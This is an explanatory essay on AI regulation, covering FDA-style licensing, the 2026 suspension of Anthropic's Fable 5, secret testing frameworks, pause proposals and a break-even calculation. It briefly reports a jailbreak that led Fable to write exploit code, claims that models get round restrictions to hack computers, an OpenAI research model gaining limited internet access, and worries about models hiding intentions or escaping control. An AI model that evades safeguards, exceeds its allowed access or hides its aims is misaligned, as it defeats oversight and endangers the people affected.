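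Other evidence makes that estimate look too high. The number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell, though by less, in Britain, which had no such law at first. Peltzman found little waste on ineffective drugs before 1962 because he assumed that doctors soon learned which drugs worked. But when the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. His study is also a poor test of whether officials are too cautious, because Congress imposed the new requirement.

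Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tested the FDA's approval standard in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). A conventional drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Lowering that figure keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones. For each of 25 of the deadliest diseases, they used data on the death and disability it causes to find the figure that would minimise the combined harm from both errors. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best figure was about 24 to 28%, so the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

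If fear of blame alone explained the FDA's behaviour, its standard should be too strict for every disease. The study's findings look more like the result of applying a single convention to very different diseases, which the agency softens in practice with faster approval routes for deadly illnesses. For AI, too, the right amount of caution depends on the stakes, but nobody can do the same calculation for an AI model because there are no figures for AI catastrophes comparable to the data on disease.

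### The Claude Fable shutdown

In June 2026 the US government limited the release of a frontier model for the first time, and it did so without a licensing law. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners who defend computer systems, and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and none had found a way to defeat them broadly.

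Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way round some of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

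The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Soon after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick used export-control powers to require government approval before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

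The two sides give different accounts of the danger. Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

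David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak no serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Officials told Politico they had begged the company for hours and used export controls as a last resort, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The officials believed Amazon's findings were proof enough.

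Officials also had an older grievance about who could use Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out.

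Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. Lutnick's department attributed the decision to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, although the order had been about them.

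There are reasons to suspect a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the administration had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be designated as one. Sacks had accused the company of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. On the other hand, the warning came from an outside company that had invested in Anthropic, and the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which it released in late June only to a small set of approved customers. The order to Anthropic, however, was backed by civil and criminal penalties. Without written reasons for either decision, an outsider can't tell whether the government treated the companies differently because of their models or because of their standing in Washington.

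About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the shutdown, so the episode does not fit the complaint that governments act too slowly. It is also a partial exception to the claim that nobody blames an official for blocking a useful product. Unlike a model refused before release, Fable already had customers around the world, so its absence was obvious and Anthropic could protest publicly.

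### An unpublished framework

The June order had promised a more orderly process, with a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. On 3 August the White House said that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking benchmarks and the threshold above which a model counts as covered, which is reasonable if publication would help attackers. But it does not classify the framework itself, which was supposed to set out how the government would protect a company's secrets during testing and which "trusted partners" would get a model early.

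More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

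This resembles the second step of R Street's account, in which large firms shape the details, but it happened in a voluntary scheme that required no licence. Many objectors prefer voluntary testing because it seems to avoid capture, but a newcomer that has never seen the rules is at a disadvantage even if nobody forces it to follow them.

### Would a statute have helped?

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño of Cato (2026) argues that the administration had created a "licensing system in disguise" that was worse than an open one, an unusual conclusion for a libertarian critic of licensing. He still considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI. But the FDA has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and answer to Congress, and companies can contest its decisions, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private under an unpublished standard. Londoño wants Congress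 to pass a law that covers only significant risks and clearly limits the regulator's powers.

He also warns that companies which refuse voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But in the Fable case, Anthropic had let the government test its model before release, and this did not protect it. If cooperating gives a company no assurance, the company has less reason to cooperate next time.

Anthropic asked for something similar on the day of the shutdown, when it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its leaked bill would require proof in court of an imminent catastrophe, which would very probably have prevented Lutnick's order. That standard may reflect what the company learned in June, its business interests, or both.

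A more sceptical reader could object that the same officials would run any new system. A statute would give them another power without removing the old ones, and an administration that disliked a company could still use export controls against it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but the models went offline anyway. Technical review would also be exposed to politics, since CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

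The case for a statute depends on how Congress writes it. The law would have to make its own procedure the only way to block a model on safety grounds, or officials could bypass it. In June, written reasons would have helped most, because Anthropic and outside experts could have checked at once whether other models behaved the same way. An appeal would have helped less, since the controls lasted only 18 days and courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Some jailbreaks will be dangerous, so officials would also need an emergency power to act within hours, with an order that expires unless they produce evidence.

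Setting deadlines for the regulator also risks rushed approvals. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. An AI regulator rushing to meet a deadline might also approve unsafe models, especially if the law automatically approved a model when the deadline passed without a decision.

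## Would a government pause backfire?

Under a pause, officials would not have to judge whether each new model is safe, because nobody could lawfully build one. Critics of a pause therefore focus more on side effects than on expertise. They argue that a halt would push AI development into worse hands, hamper safety research, need intrusive enforcement and never end. The severity of these effects depends mostly on how long the pause lasts and whether one country pauses or all do.

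### Would the work move elsewhere?

In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole replied in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* that a halt by democracies alone would erode their lead over China. They cite the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret. This example is evidence against treaties that nobody can check. The 1972 treaty had no inspections and a germ laboratory is easy to hide, but training a frontier model currently takes enormous data centres, which are harder to hide.

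*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* presents the same worry as a short story. The United States shuts its AI laboratories out of fear, and some of the researchers leave for India and Australia. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but the countries doing the work care less about safety. The essay presents its stories as illustrations of patterns rather than as predictions.

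Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), explains why American politics might make a pause backfire. An effective pause needs an enforceable treaty, which would take years to negotiate. The coalition for a pause also includes people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and these causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does. Leicht expects this coalition to pass a domestic halt before an election and leave the treaty for later. Investment would then move to whichever country refused to join, making the domestic halt worse than either a pause under a treaty or no pause at all.

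Pause advocates have answered that national security officials would fight a halt that bound only the United States, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht finds this too convenient, since it requires a movement strong enough to win a pause but too weak to stop officials from delaying it. The advocates' view has some precedent in the Senate's 95 to 0 vote in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries but not developing ones.

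The advocates also care much less about who leads, because if a superintelligent system would escape anyone's control, a Chinese one is no worse than an American one. But a person can want a worldwide pause and still doubt a partial one. *We're not ready*, an essay that puts the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10%, takes this position.

### Military work and safety research

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election, but have strong reasons to build military AI. He says they would restrict private developers while continuing to race each other, as they did with nuclear technology. The nuclear example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because nuclear weapons came before nuclear power, so strict civilian rules cannot have started the arms race. It still shows that a government may exempt itself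 from the rules it imposes on others. A reader of the essay replied that leaving companies unregulated would not keep governments out of AI either.

Rules could also misdirect people who work on safety. In another story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a safety researcher called Alice suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager orders her to fix a minor fault in face recognition instead, because the regulator will not approve the launch until the fault is fixed. The rules were written before the technique that worries her was invented. This objection applies mainly to licensing, since a company barred from launching anything needs no approval, but it would also apply to a pause that ended in a licensing regime.

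A more direct objection is that researchers learn to control AI by working with it. According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, which they could already control fairly well. But a pause starting now would leave them with much stronger models that they cannot reliably control, so they would have plenty to study for a few years. One of Robin Hanson's readers made the related argument that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from careless mistakes that slower companies could avoid.

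*Pause For Thought* describes a further problem called compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so developers can suddenly train much larger models when it ends. Researchers then get less time to study the steps in between. Advocates who answered Leicht think this matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI does AI research without human help.

### Enforcement

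Thierer warned that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to the R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, which excerpts a TIME article. That looks exaggerated at present, because even Leicht says that frontier AI depends on huge data centres and a complex supply chain, which makes its builders easy to track.

A pause would become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Hanson (2026), in *AI pause regs look risky*, estimates that the cost of using AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, a $1 billion task would cost $1 million three years later. Regulators who began with a few American and Chinese firms would have to watch more and more companies and countries, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised chips. Because no clear line separates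 AI from other software, Hanson fears that regulators would end up controlling most software. He also thinks enforcement would in effect require a world government.

Hanson's figure is for the cost of using a model to answer questions. The cost of training a frontier model may fall more slowly, but enforcement would still get harder every year, so the surveillance objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one.

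### Would a temporary halt become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that a temporary pause would probably be hard to lift, because nobody could prove that a model was not hiding its intentions. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Hanson thinks the word "pause" is misleading, because nobody seems close to a solution that would let regulators relax.

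Some past moratoriums ended within a few years, while others, such as bans on human cloning, have lasted. Biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed within about two years under new safety guidelines. In 2014, the American government paused funding for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it ended the pause in 2017.

Barnett's best example is Germany. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel had postponed the closures only in late 2010, against strong public opposition, so the moratorium returned the country to its earlier policy. The case suggests that a temporary halt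 becomes permanent when much of the public already wanted the technology gone.

That may not reassure people who fear a permanent AI pause. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, writes in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that the public "substantially hates AI", and she expects a first pause to make later ones easier. One of her readers doubted that the public hates AI, because AI apps have topped the download charts for years.

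American nuclear power is a weaker precedent. Capacity has barely grown since 1990, and Barnett partly blames regulators who could keep tightening the rules. Safety rules did add cost and delay, but utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, got their licences in 2012 and still came into service about seven years late, at more than twice the planned cost.

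Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970 and makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Opponents can sue if they think a study is inadequate. Tabarrok points out that some oil and gas projects have exemptions that wind and solar farms lack, so a law that environmentalists fought for is now slowing the replacement of fossil fuels. This is a good example of regulation working against its purpose, and Congress took until 2023 to set firm deadlines for the studies. But the law requires case-by-case review, so the example is a better argument against licensing than against a simple halt.

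### The reply that doing nothing is worse

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Tabarrok in the comments on the essay. He wrote that advocates of regulation know it often misfires or gets captured, but argue that "we have to try" because a world that does not regulate human-level AI is in even greater danger. He wants only some kinds of regulation. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, and at most he would move the research into a single United Nations project.

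Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, distrusted this form of argument. If someone thinks the world is probably doomed, the world's best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case their drastic action could ruin things. Ngo thought that rules strict enough for the most worried people might lead to totalitarian government, or put officials who would do worse than companies in charge of making AI safe. Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would forbid surgery on a patient who would probably die without it. That comparison works only if the diagnosis is fairly certain, and he and Ngo disagree about the diagnosis. Another commenter, Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, thought that advanced AI itself made totalitarianism more likely and supported a pause partly for that reason.

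Another reader asked why anyone would trust companies that think only about the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that markets make owners care about the future. A retiring farmer avoids exhausting the soil because that would lower the price of the farm. His argument holds for damage to the owner's own property, but a company's share price cannot fall below zero, however many other people a catastrophe harms.

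Leicht proposes transparency first, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix whatever problems the audits find. That order leaves enough time if dangerous systems are decades away, but not if they arrive within two or three years. The advocates who answered Leicht also asked what he would do if the audits showed that only a global pause could make the risk acceptable.

### Is a cap simpler than a licence?

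Kokotajlo also favored a pause because he thought it would be harder to capture than more nuanced rules. Sanders similarly claimed that calling for a slowdown doesn't require great expertise, in the remark that became the headline of Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). If they are right, a pause avoids much of the objection about ignorant officials. Slow officials are also less of a problem, because each month they spend writing the rules for ending a pause prolongs it, which is what the advocates want.

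Grace argues that governments should begin a pause before they are sure of the danger, because "pulling the brakes" takes time. Some of her readers pointed out that the June order against Anthropic's Fable model worked within hours. But that order stopped people from using the model and did not stop anyone from developing a stronger one. Halting only releases could reduce safety, because outside researchers could not examine new systems.

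The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 is less simple than the slogan. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main parts:

- A permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- A pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
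- Penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
- A policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Fortune. The bill would therefore replace the pause with licensing, and every objection to licensing would then apply.

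Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) attacks the bill's definitions. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait (a trait that could lead to superintelligence). One of the six listed traits is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Yet the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If the sponsors are right about what these models can do, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell.

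Some advocates would welcome a ban on possessing existing models, because they think today's models are already too close to the danger. But such a ban goes much further than a pause on building stronger ones. Officials would also have to decide whether a model accelerates research "greatly", which is the kind of technical judgement that a simple cap is supposed to avoid. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

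A physical cap would be easier to enforce. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. An inspector can recognise a building site without knowing anything about AI, and fewer new data centres would mean less compute overhang. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, and the ban would also stop data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

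### A break-even calculation

Barnett and Kokotajlo also discussed how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would soon end death from disease and old age, a one-year delay would mean the deaths of about 0.7% of people now alive. To save more lives than it loses, the pause would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted this figure for people who care mostly about the present generation, and expected a well-timed pause to improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much more than 10%, found it hard to see how any policy could reduce it by that much, but thought a pause might plausibly reduce it by more than 0.7 points.

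Neither of them included the chance of backfire in the sum. It can be added as follows:

net gain = (chance it helps × cut in risk) − (chance it backfires × rise in risk)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year pause is worth it only if it cuts the expected risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. The pause has a 30% chance of cutting the risk by 5 points and a 20% chance of backfiring and raising it by 3, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected cut is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 points, so the pause is worth it. If the chance of backfire is 30%, the expected cut falls to 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 points and the pause is not worth it. The answer changes at about 27%, and nobody can estimate the chance of backfire accurately enough to tell 20% from 30%.

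The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **Only people alive now count.** Including future generations lowers the bar almost to zero, because a year's delay costs them little and extinction would prevent them from existing.
- **AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived.** If it prevented only half of them, the bar would be 0.35 points and the pause would pass in both cases.
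- **The pause ends on time.** Suppose there is a 10% chance that it lasts ten years. The expected delay is then 1.9 years and the bar rises to about 1.3 points, so the pause fails in both cases unless the extra years make AI safer.

Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause at the right moment would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If he is right, the longer pause would do about twice as much good, but ten times as many lives would be lost. This is why people who use this kind of calculation worry so much that a pause could become permanent.

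### What the companies' own pauses show

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

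In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

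OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop training, fix a security problem and start again. But they are poor evidence about whether a government pause would end on time, because OpenAI wanted to restart and needed nobody's permission. The estimate for Anthropic doesn't mean that a binding pause would achieve almost nothing, because Anthropic's competitors kept working and it chose which of its own work to delay. A law that stopped every company could postpone dangerous capabilities for much longer. Unlike a voluntary pause, though, it would also give companies a reason to hide their work or move it abroad.

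Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also stop, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Nuclear testing is an example of the difference a binding agreement can make. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, and none of them has openly tested a weapon there since.
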